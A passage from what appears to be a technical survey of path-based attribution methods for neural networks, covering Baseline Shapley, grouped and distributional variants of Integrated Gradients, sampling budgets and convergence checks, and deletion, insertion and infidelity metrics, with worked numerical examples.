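When each feature makes a single jump at a random time, only the order of the jumps matters, and every order is equally likely. The average over all $n!$ orders of $n$ features is Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with a fixed reference. For $x_1x_2$, moving $x_1$ first gives (0, 1) and moving $x_2$ first gives (1, 0), so the average is (1/2, 1/2), the same as on the straight line. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the two orders also average to (1/2, 1/2).

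When one feature changes at a time, each is credited with exactly the change in output it causes. Baseline Shapley therefore needs no gradients and also works for models without useful ones, such as ensembles of decision trees.

The straight line is a limit of such averages. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's move into $m$ equal parts and apply the Shapley value to the parts as if they were separate features. The paths become random walks on a grid, where each step moves one feature by a small amount. As $m$ grows, the walks concentrate around the diagonal of the grid, and for a smooth function the attributions approach those of IG.

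Giving every order the same weight is also a choice. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes equal weights as the ones that assume least about the order, and quotes Lloyd Shapley's remark that his value rests on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". The usual axioms don't require equal weights, since those in the theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues repaired hold for any weighted average over monotone paths, as long as the weights don't depend on the model. Requiring symmetry narrows the choice but still allows IG, SPI and Baseline Shapley.

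### Moving features in groups

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single order takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) reduces this number by moving many features at once. The method puts the features in a random order, cuts the order into consecutive groups of $m$ features, and moves one group after another. The features in a group move together along a straight line, and IG divides the credit among them. The exact version averages over all orders. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and one group of all the features gives IG.

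Suppose a model computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and ignores two further features, and the groups have two features each. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ land in the same group in a third of the orders, where they get (1, 0), as on the straight line. In the other orders they move separately and get (1/2, 1/2) on average. The result is

$$\tfrac13(1, 0) + \tfrac23\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big) = \big(\tfrac23, \tfrac13\big).$$

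Without the two ignored features, groups of two would have given (1, 0). So the split between two features can depend on how many others the model ignores, which isn't true of IG or Baseline Shapley. In an image with thousands of features, adding a few more has a negligible effect.

With eight equal groups, two given pixels move together in only about an eighth of the orders, so the result should be much closer to Baseline Shapley than to IG. Schut and colleagues compared the method with an estimate of Baseline Shapley from 10,000 random orders, using 40 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured error as the squared difference between the two maps divided by the squared size of the reference map. As expected, the error was close to zero with eight or more groups. With a single group, which is IG, it stayed above 1.1. A map of all zeros has an error of 1, so by this measure IG's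 maps were further from Baseline Shapley than a blank map was. For large photographs they had no converged estimate to compare with, but the partial comparisons they could make looked similar.

MMBS, the Monte Carlo version, draws a random order of the groups and evaluates the gradient at one random point on each group's line. The errors average out over many draws, but completeness and symmetry hold only in expectation. For example, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with reference −2 and input 1, the gradient at a random point of −1/2 is zero, so the feature gets zero attribution even though the output rises by 1.

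The choice of reference remains just as important. Schut and colleagues tried five references for a photograph of a toucan. The model gave the class "toucan" a probability below 0.5% for all five, yet both IG and MMBS produced a visibly different map with each.

### Reveal-IG

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace the moving input with a moving probability distribution. Their method, Reveal-IG, begins with a broad distribution that contains little information about the input and gradually narrows it around the input's actual values. The quantity it explains is the model's expected output,

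$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}[F(z)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the distribution $q_\theta$. For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own normal distribution. The mean $\mu_i$ starts at 0 (the average over the training data) and ends at $x_i$, while the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.25. Each feature's attribution adds up the effects of both changes along the path:

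$$A_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,d\mu_i + \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\,d\sigma_i .$$

For $F = x^2$ at $x = 2$, the expected output is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. The moving mean contributes 4 and the shrinking spread contributes $0.25^2 - 1 \approx -0.94$, for a total of about 3.06. IG from 0 gives 4. Completeness holds only for the expected output, so the attributions explain the average output over slightly noisy copies of the input.

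Murphy and Shrestha contrast this with methods that compute attributions along sampled paths and then average them. For images the contrast is smaller than it sounds. A draw from the distribution can be written as $z(t) = \mu(t) + \sigma(t)\varepsilon$, with the noise $\varepsilon$ fixed along the whole path. Substituting this into the integral gives

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(z(t)\big)\,z_i'(t)\,dt\right],$$

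which is an average of finished path attributions. If the mean and the standard deviation both change at a steady rate, each path is a straight line from a noise image to a slightly noisy copy of the input. Reveal-IG for images is then ordinary IG averaged over noise references, with noise left at the other end as well.

The difference is real for tabular data, where the distribution covers the values that a feature takes in the training data and only their weights change. Suppose a feature is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, the input has the value 2, and a model that uses only this feature outputs 0, 9 and 6 for the three values. As the weights move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0, 0, 1), the expected output goes from 5 to 6, so the feature gets an attribution of 1. The method never evaluates the model at values the feature doesn't take, such as 1.4, and it needs no gradients of the model, so it also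 works for decision trees. But it draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that don't occur together.

To show the benefit of smoothing, Murphy and Shrestha used a function of two features that is flat except for one bump. They moved the bump in a circle around the reference and recorded the attributions at a fixed input. IG's attributions changed sharply as the bump crossed the straight line from the reference to the input, even though the bump was far from the input. A bump just beside the line slopes across it, which raises one feature's credit and lowers the other's by the same amount. The effect was weaker for Reveal-IG, because its early distributions are wide enough to blur the bump.

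### When single paths disagree

Averaging removes noise if the individual results scatter around a true value. IG's speckle fits this description reasonably well, because it comes from gradients that fluctuate from region to region and partly cancel over many paths. The results from the two orders for $x_1x_2$ don't scatter around a true value, because a network receives all its features at once and neither order is the true one. Averaging (0, 1) and (1, 0) evenly divides credit that belongs to both features jointly.

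*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) uses a model of survival on the Titanic as an example. The model predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. Starting from the average prediction, Gosiewska and Biecek fixed his features one at a time and recorded how many percentage points the prediction changed at each step.

| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
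|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |

Second class lowers the prediction in one order and raises it considerably in the other. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, gave class +24, which doesn't show this disagreement. Age and class together add about 75 points in both orders, so the orders differ only in how they divide that sum between them.

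Gosiewska and Biecek recommend drawing random orders and reporting the interquartile range of each feature's contributions next to the average. They call this range the uncertainty of the explanation, which is a little misleading. With 100 random orders for $x_1x_2$, the standard error of the average is about 0.05 and would shrink with more orders, but the standard deviation between orders would stay at 0.5 because it comes from the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

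The spread is still worth reporting because it can distinguish cases that have the same average. For example, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one of the features is 1. When the input is (1,1) and the reference is (0,0), whichever feature changes first gets +1 and the other gets −1, so both average to zero. A feature that the model ignores also averages to zero, but it has no spread.

A wide spread shows that features interact, but not which ones. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore also compute the effect of fixing two features together, minus their separate effects. For $x_1x_2$ with a zero reference, each feature has no effect alone and the pair has an effect of 1, which describes the function better than (1/2, 1/2) does. Checking every pair is practical for a table with ten columns but not for a photograph. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes another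 measure of what the Shapley value leaves out, intended to warn users against overinterpreting that value.

The spread depends on the path distribution, so anyone who reports it should also say how they drew the paths. For $x_1x_2$ under SPI, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.04 as $\alpha$ goes from near 0 to 100, although the model is the same. A small spread also doesn't mean that an attribution is right. On every monotone path from a black reference, a black pixel gets zero attribution, so its spread is zero even if the network relies on that pixel.

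## What sampling costs and how the error shrinks

Averaging over many references or paths takes more computation, and a method can score well simply because its designers gave it a larger budget. With $R$ references and $m$ steps on the path from each, the integral takes

$$N = R \times m$$

gradient evaluations. A hundred references with 50 steps each need 5,000 evaluations for a single input, against 50 for ordinary IG with the same number of steps. The count is the same if $R$ stands for random paths from one reference.

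Many methods also have to build the path, and this work doesn't appear in $N$.

| Method | Extra work | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | Singular value decomposition of each colour channel | Every input |
| Enhanced IG | Training an autoencoder | Once per dataset |
| Manifold IG | Training a VAE, then optimising the path | Once per dataset, then every input |
| Geodesic IG for few features | Gradients along every link of a graph, then a shortest-path search | Once per graph, then every input |
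| Geodesic IG for images | Optimising all points on the path | Every input |
| AGI, IG², FRInGe | Searching outward from the input | Every path |
| Causal IG | Training models that predict features from their causes | Once per dataset |

Salek and Enguehard calculate that explaining $N$ inputs with Geodesic IG takes $50N$ gradients if each point has 5 neighbours and each link has 10 steps, the same number as IG with 50 steps. This count is correct only if the graph's points are the inputs to explain, and it is too low if the graph has more points than that. Their experiment with the two crescents used 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each. At 10 steps per link, such a graph needs up to 1.5 million gradients. That is up to 150 per input when spread over all 10,000 points, but explaining only one input still requires the gradients for the whole graph.

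### One step per reference

Suppose a user can afford $N$ evaluations and wants the average attribution over a distribution of references. More references leave fewer steps for each path. To find the best split, take one feature and let

$$Z = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

be the credit from one random reference $x'$ and one random position $\alpha$. For a fixed reference, the mean of $Z$ over all positions is the IG attribution from that reference. The variance of $Z$ therefore has two parts:

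$$A = \mathrm{Var}_{x'}\big(\mathbb{E}_\alpha[Z \mid x']\big), \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(Z \mid x')\big].$$

$A$ measures how much the finished attributions differ between references, and $B$ how much the credit fluctuates along a single path. Averaging $m$ random points on one path divides $B$ by $m$ but leaves $A$ as it was. Averaging over $R$ independent references then divides both by $R$:

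$$\text{variance} = \frac{A}{R} + \frac{B}{Rm} = \frac{mA + B}{N}.$$

The variance grows with $m$, so one point per reference is best whatever the values of $A$ and $B$. For $A = 4$, $B = 1$ and $N = 50$:

| Points per path, $m$ | References, $R$ | $A/R$ | $B/(Rm)$ | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
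| 50 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 2.00 |

All three splits use 50 random points in total, so they have the same error from sampling along the paths. They differ only in how many references those points cover. Using all 50 on one reference gives an accurate answer for that reference but a poor estimate of the average over references.

This is why Expected Gradients draws a new reference for every gradient. Erion and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with full IG took up to 30 times as long as standard training. They also used the other examples in a training batch as references, to read less data. For attribution maps of trained models, they used 100 draws.

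The result depends on what the user wants to estimate. If the question concerns one particular reference, $A$ isn't an error at all and every step should go to that path. The same applies to a fixed list of references that the user intends to cover completely. The derivation also assumes that a new reference costs nothing. If preparing each reference and its path costs as much as $c$ gradient evaluations, the budget is $N = R(m + c)$ and the variance becomes

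$$\frac{(m + c)(A + B/m)}{N},$$

which is smallest at $m = \sqrt{cB/A}$. With the values above and $c = 100$, the best choice is 5 points per path. Methods that search for a path or optimise one should therefore take several points from it, though often fewer than the 50 or 200 that are customary for a single reference.

### Why Causal IG needs more points per path

A single point is enough for Expected Gradients because the speed of each feature, $x_i - x_i'$, is the same everywhere on a straight line. Causal IG also needs the speed of the remainder $h_i$, the part of a feature that its causes don't explain, and the remainder generally follows a curve. Michiels and colleagues estimate its speed from two neighbouring points:

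$$\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha} \approx \frac{h_i(\alpha_p) - h_i(\alpha_{p-1})}{\alpha_p - \alpha_{p-1}} .$$

If $h_i = \alpha^2$, the true speed at $\alpha = 1$ is 2. Estimating it from points 0.1 apart gives 1.9, but points 1 apart give 1. Spreading a fixed budget over more references moves the points on each path further apart, which increases this error. Unlike random error, it doesn't average out over references.

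Michiels and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 path points per input. The feature ranking was closer to the true causal effects with one reference and 100 steps than with ten references and 10 steps each. The single reference was all zeros and the ten were random, which could have contributed to the difference, but the result agrees with the argument.

Not every curved path has this problem. Spectral IG's gates and Blur IG's filter have formulas for how fast each pixel changes, so one random point on either path could give an unbiased estimate. Guided IG and SAMP have a different problem. They can't use isolated points because reaching a point requires computing all the steps before it.

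Computing a full path for every reference is slow. On simulated gene data, Causal IG took 494 seconds to compute attributions for all the test cells (about 2,800 on average) with one reference, and 18.4 hours with 100.

### Random points and evenly spaced points

With random points, the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many evaluations. Evenly spaced points do better along a smooth path. For $F = x^2$ with reference 0 and input 1, the gradient at position $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, and the usual sum gives

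$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{2k}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m},$$

where the exact attribution is 1.

| Steps | Error, evenly spaced | Standard error, random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Kamalov and colleagues give these two rates, $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/m$, for path-sampled IG. They confirmed on a smooth function of three variables that the deterministic sum converges faster. Their single weighted sum needs $m$ evaluations, while sampling $R$ references and integrating from each would need $R \times m$.

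The $1/m$ rate comes from taking the gradient at the end of each interval. Taking it at the midpoint requires the same number of gradient evaluations and is exact for $x^2$. For smooth functions, the midpoint error falls as $1/m^2$. ReLU networks aren't smooth, because the gradient jumps at each boundary between linear regions. Once the steps are much finer than the regions, the midpoint error falls only as about $1/m$. When the steps are coarser than the regions, the gradient at each step is more or less arbitrary, and evenly spaced points behave much like random ones.

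Fifty evenly spaced points can cover a path, because a path has one dimension. The space of photographs has too many dimensions for a grid of practical size to cover it. The error from sampling $R$ references therefore still falls as $1/\sqrt{R}$, and a finer sum along each path can't reduce it.

### The completeness gap and what it misses

The exact attributions of a real network are unknown, so users need some other way to tell whether they have taken enough steps. Completeness provides one. The completeness gap is the relative difference between the sum of the computed attributions and the output difference they should add up to:

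$$\text{gap} = \frac{\big|\sum_i \hat{A}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\big|}{\big|F(x) - F(x')\big|},$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the computed attribution of feature $i$. It costs almost nothing, since it needs only the outputs at the two ends. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to add steps if the gap exceeds 5%.

The number of steps this takes varies widely between models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral converged reasonably well at about 500, while Qwen was more erratic, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applied IG to networks that predict a property of porous crystals. For one of these networks, 96.4% of the crystals had a gap within 5% at 256 steps, and 99.2% did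 at 512. These step counts are well above the 50 common in image studies.

Individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. For $F = x_1^2 + x_1 - x_2^2$ with reference (0,0) and input (1,1), the exact attributions are (2, −1), which sum to 1.

| Steps | Computed attributions | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −2) | 1 | 0 |
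| 4 | (2.25, −1.25) | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | (2.02, −1.02) | 1 | 0 |

The gap is zero at every step count, even though a single step doubles the size of the second attribution. In general, the gap measures the error in the integral of the summed gradients. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, point out that it is only a lower bound on the total error of the separate attributions. Errors across an image's tens of thousands of pixels can offset one another, so the total error could be much larger than the gap.

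Doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions feature by feature is a better test. In the example, going from one step to two changes the attributions from (3, −2) to (2.5, −1.5), which reveals the error. In the metal-organic study, an attribution counted as stable if doubling the steps changed it by no more than 5% plus a tiny fixed allowance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of weather and climate, computes the gap and also correlates the attributions from $m$ steps with those from $2m$. The correlation stays at 1 if every attribution is too large by the same factor, but the gap would show that error.

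*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a network's output among routes through its layers. It compares the routes' contributions with those from a 512-step run, using 1,012 images of one class and a black reference. The overall gap was below 1% of the output difference even with the fewest steps, but every route got a contribution of exactly zero for 179 of the images at 8 steps and for 38 at 16 steps. By 64 steps, the error in individual contributions was at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

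Dividing the gap by the difference between the outputs at the reference and the input also gives a meaningless result when that difference is close to zero. Michiels and colleagues avoid this by dividing the total gap over many inputs by the total output difference. They also leave their attributions as computed. Rescaling them to sum to the right total would close the gap without correcting the errors in them.

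Users can also use such checks to decide which references need more steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 references and 2,048 for the other five. That makes 73,216 evaluations, or 28% of the number needed to use 2,048 steps for every reference. The actual reduction is smaller because the count leaves out earlier runs and diagnostic checks. Nobody ran all 128 references at 2,048 steps to compare the accuracy.

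### Placing the steps where they matter

Evenly spaced steps waste effort where the gradient barely changes. On a stretch with a constant gradient, one step gives the exact answer however long the stretch is. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity to integrate, the error of a sum over the points $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \dots$ is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2 .$$

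Swain and Singhi choose the points that minimise this bound, and they do so once per model:

1. Compute the gradients for 200 images at 128 evenly spaced points.
2. Estimate how fast each feature's credit changes between neighbouring points, and average the absolute values over features and images.
3. Search for the set of points with the smallest bound, and use it for all other images.

With many points, the best spacing is proportional to $1/\sqrt{|g'|}$, so the points should be twice as close together where the gradient changes four times as fast. For Inception V3 and a black reference, the gradients change fastest at about 10% of the way along the line, when the image becomes bright enough to recognise. On the Blur IG path this happens at about 80%.

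The table gives the average completeness gap on about 40,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, even spacing | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| IG, optimised | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, even spacing | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Blur IG, optimised | 27% | 12% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided IG, even spacing | 79% | 79% | 73% | 61% |
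| Guided IG, optimised | 67% | 73% | 71% | 61% |

With optimised spacing, Blur IG needs about a quarter as many points, since 16 match 64 evenly spaced ones. For IG the reduction is less than twofold and disappears at 128 points. Optimising the spacing takes $200 \times 128 = 25{,}600$ gradient evaluations. Cutting Blur IG from 64 points to 16 saves 48 evaluations per image, so it takes about 530 images to make up for the optimisation.

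Ordinary IG's average gap was still above the recommended 5% at 128 steps, so a map made with 50 steps, as is common, contains substantial numerical error on this network. Guided IG's gap hardly shrinks as steps are added. Swain and Singhi explain that its path depends on the number and position of the steps, so adding steps changes the path as well as the accuracy of the sum. Guided IG satisfies completeness in theory, but 100 or so steps may not come close to it.

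*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) places steps where the output changes most. The method first runs the model forward at $N$ evenly spaced points to find where the output rises, then distributes $M$ gradient steps in proportion to the rise. The paper recommends $N = M$, usually 50. In one example, 31 of the 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the line, and the resulting map looked as good as one from 600 evenly spaced steps. The preliminary passes need no gradients, so they add less computation than 50 more gradient steps would.

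A steep rise in the output isn't the same as a rapid change in the gradient, however, and the numerical error depends on the gradient. Walker and colleagues found that their placement made only a minor difference to ordinary IG. It matters more for their own method because that method also changes the integral. Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is rising:

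$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{dF(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

This suppresses the gradients from flat stretches, which add speckle to IG's maps. Walker and colleagues claim that their method keeps IG's axioms as long as the output never falls along the path, but it loses two of them even then. The attributions sum to

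$$\int_0^1 \left(\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\right)^2 d\alpha,$$

which generally differs from $F(x) - F(x')$. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with reference 0 and input 2, the method gives $x$ a credit of 2, although the output rises by only 1. It also violates linearity, because doubling the model's output multiplies every attribution by four. Where the output falls along the path, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of the credit. The maps may still rank pixels well, but they no longer divide up the output difference, and the completeness gap can't serve as a check on them.

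### Paying once, or integrating exactly

Work that doesn't depend on the individual input is done only once, so it takes less time per input when a user explains many inputs. In Michiels and colleagues' gene experiment, training the models that predict features from their causes took about 21 minutes. Spread over some 2,800 test cells, that is about 0.44 seconds per cell, compared with 0.18 seconds for the attribution itself. With ten times as many cells, the training time would be 0.04 seconds per cell. Training a VAE for Manifold IG or optimising the step positions can also be spread over many inputs, whereas Geodesic IG for images has to optimise a new path for every input.

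For a ReLU network, a program can also compute the integral exactly by finding every boundary between linear regions on the line and adding up the pieces. Swain and Singhi say that a 2019 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, which does this, needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large networks and can't handle components that aren't piecewise linear, such as attention.

A designer can also choose an architecture that makes the integral easy to compute. If a network has no bias terms and scaling the input by a positive factor always scales the output by the same factor, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. IG then equals the gradient at the input times the input, so computing it takes only one gradient evaluation.

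Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, allow any reference and more varied interactions. They build graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules, from linear operations and the polynomial activation $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned parameter. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial:

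1. After $L$ blocks, the output is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ in the input features.
2. Its gradient along the straight line has degree at most $2^L - 1$.
3. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule with specially placed and weighted points, is exact up to degree $2m - 1$ with $m$ points.
4. So $m = 2^{L-1}$ points give the exact integral, apart from rounding.

For $F = x^4$ with reference 0 and input 1, the case $L = 2$, the gradient is $4\alpha^3$. Averaging it at two points, about 0.211 and 0.789, gives exactly 1. The usual sum with two steps, at 0.5 and 1, gives 2.25.

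A network with three blocks needs 4 points and one with five needs 16, but one with ten would need 512, so the advantage over ordinary sums shrinks as networks get deeper. Repeated squaring can also make values inside the network very large, which is one reason Feng and colleagues use a moderate number of blocks. The guarantee applies to scores before they are converted to probabilities, and it doesn't extend to an existing ReLU network. The method removes the numerical error, but the result still depends on the reference and the straight path as much as before.

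### Measured times and equal budgets

Kim and colleagues timed several methods on an NVIDIA B200 graphics processor.

| Method | Steps | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 200 | 1.05 | 5.2 |
| Spectral IG | 200 | 1.21 | 6.0 |
| SAMP | 2,040 on average | About 12 | About 5.9 |

Spectral IG's decomposition and the reconstruction of its intermediate images add only 16% to IG's running time. SAMP is about ten times slower than methods such as Spectral IG by Kim and colleagues' own figures, although they call it "nearly six times slower". It is slow because it takes ten times as many steps, with one path that inserts features and another that removes them.

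These times are for a batch size of 1, which hides an advantage of paths that don't depend on the model. A program can construct all 200 points of IG or Spectral IG before computing any gradients, then process many of them in parallel. Guided IG and SAMP can't do this, so they should be even slower by comparison on a processor with spare memory.

Studies differ in what they hold equal when they compare methods.

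| Comparison | Held equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | About 200 steps for most path methods | SAMP takes 2,040 steps, AGI up to 15 for each of 10 classes |
| Walker and colleagues | 50 steps for IG and Integrated Decision Gradients | 50 extra forward passes for the new method, default settings for Guided IG and AGI |
| Swain and Singhi | Number of points per image | One-off preparation for optimised spacing |
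| Michiels and colleagues, synthetic data | 100 path points per input | Choice and number of references |
| Michiels and colleagues, gene data | 100 steps per path | 1 reference or 100 |
| Kamalov and colleagues | Gradient evaluations | Random or evenly spaced sampling |

Only Kamalov and colleagues isolate the effect of the sampling scheme under an equal budget, and they use a toy function. Methods with the same number of steps can also need different amounts of compute. IG² needs the gradient of the distance between representations as well as the gradient of the output, so its 201 steps take roughly twice as much compute as 200 steps of IG. Methods that weight their references by how well the resulting maps score need extra passes to compute those scores.

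Comparing methods at an equal budget favours those that converge quickly. Researchers who want to know whether one path gives better attributions than another should instead run both until doubling the steps no longer changes the result. They should fix the number of gradient evaluations, including any used in preparation, when they want to know which method to use with limited computation. Yang and colleagues' recalibration experiments, which had a budget of 50 evaluations, address this second question. A comparison at 200 steps is not enough to fully answer either question if one method has converged by then and another, such as Guided IG, has not.

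## Tests that perturb single inputs

Choosing a method for a given budget requires scoring its attribution maps without knowing the correct ones. Local metrics perturb single inputs and are based on the idea that removing a pixel with a high attribution should lower the output considerably.

### Deletion, insertion and DiffID

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two most popular tests. The deletion test has three steps:

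1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace them in that order, a few at a time, and record the model's probability for the original class after each batch.
3. Plot this probability against the fraction of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. Both tests use only the ranking of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the result, and neither test checks completeness.

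Suppose a model computes $F = 0.6\,x_1x_2 + 0.4\,x_3$ and ignores $x_4$. The input is (1,1,1,1), and the test replaces features with zero. IG with a zero reference gives attributions of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0), so one possible ranking is $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$. The table compares this ranking with $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$. The numbered columns give the output after replacing (deletion) or restoring (insertion) that many features.

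| Test and ranking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, $x_1$ first | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, $x_3$ first | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Insertion, $x_1$ first | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Insertion, $x_3$ first | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.575 |

Each area is measured under straight lines joining the points. For the top row it is $(1/2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.225$. Starting with $x_1$ gives a better deletion score, because removing it eliminates everything $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute together. For insertion, the score is better when starting with $x_3$, because $x_1$ adds nothing until $x_2$ is back.

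*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper attribution maps did better on the deletion test and coarser ones on the insertion test. It treats deletion as the better test because deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

Yang and colleagues proposed DiffID, which combines the two. For each fraction $\delta$, it replaces the lowest-ranked pixels in one copy of the image and the highest-ranked pixels in another, then subtracts the outputs:

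$$\mathrm{DiffID}(\delta) = F\big(x \text{ with the lowest } \delta \text{ replaced}\big) - F\big(x \text{ with the highest } \delta \text{ replaced}\big).$$

(The formula printed in their paper keeps the same pixels in both terms, which would make the difference zero for every map.) The area under this curve is the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the example it is 0.25 with $x_1$ first and 0.30 with $x_3$ first.

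The test takes a difference because replacing pixels can confuse a model even if they carried no useful information. Both copies have the same number of replaced pixels, so if the confusion depends mainly on that number, it cancels. Consistent with this, the difference was about zero for random rankings in Yang and colleagues' experiments, although the raw scores varied greatly between networks. Random rankings scored 0.227 on both insertion and deletion for one network, and 0.355 and 0.356 for another.

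Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation is incomplete. The highest-ranked pixels often form a block over the object, while the lowest-ranked ones surround it. A hole in the middle of an image may disrupt the network's predictions more or less than a missing background does.

### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Other metrics use the size of the attributions as well as their order. Ancona and colleagues say that a method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

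$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to zero}).$$

When $S$ contains all the features, the condition is completeness with a zero reference. Meeting the condition for every $n$ is usually impossible. For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires attributions of (1, 1), which sum to 2, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared, including IG, satisfy the condition for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

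They therefore measure how nearly a method satisfies it:

1. For one input and one value of $n$, draw 100 random sets of $n$ features, with every feature equally likely.
2. For each set, add up the attributions and record how much the output changes when those features become zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the changes.
4. Average the correlation over 1,000 inputs, and repeat for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

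In the four-feature example, we can use every set instead of a sample. The table compares IG with occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and uses the resulting change in output as that feature's attribution. Occlusion gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0).

| $n$ | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Occlusion is exact for single features by construction, but it counts the joint contribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$ twice. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments on real networks, its correlation fell steadily as $n$ increased. A paper that reports results for only one value of $n$ can therefore make either method look better.

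A correlation ignores scale, so a method could overstate every attribution tenfold and still get a perfect score. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, measures the squared error instead:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, and $\Phi$ contains the attributions per unit of change. For IG, $\Phi_i = A_i/(x_i - x_i')$. If $I$ moves a set of features to the reference, $I^\top\Phi$ is the sum of their attributions, so infidelity is the average squared violation of the Sensitivity-n condition. In the example, with random pairs of features, IG and occlusion both have an infidelity of 0.06, even though their correlations differ.

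The choice of random change largely determines which method wins. Yeh and colleagues worked out the explanation with the lowest infidelity for several choices:

| Change to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature changes by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| One feature becomes zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features become zero, with suitable weights | Shapley value with a zero reference |
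| All features move to the reference together | Any complete method |

Any path method satisfies the last row, whatever its path. A good infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of $I$.

### Stability under small changes

The word "sensitivity" has three meanings in this literature. The sensitivity axiom, as Sarpong and Commey state it, requires a non-zero attribution for any feature that changes the prediction. Sensitivity-n compares sums of attributions with changes in the output. In the name max-sensitivity, the word refers to how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly:

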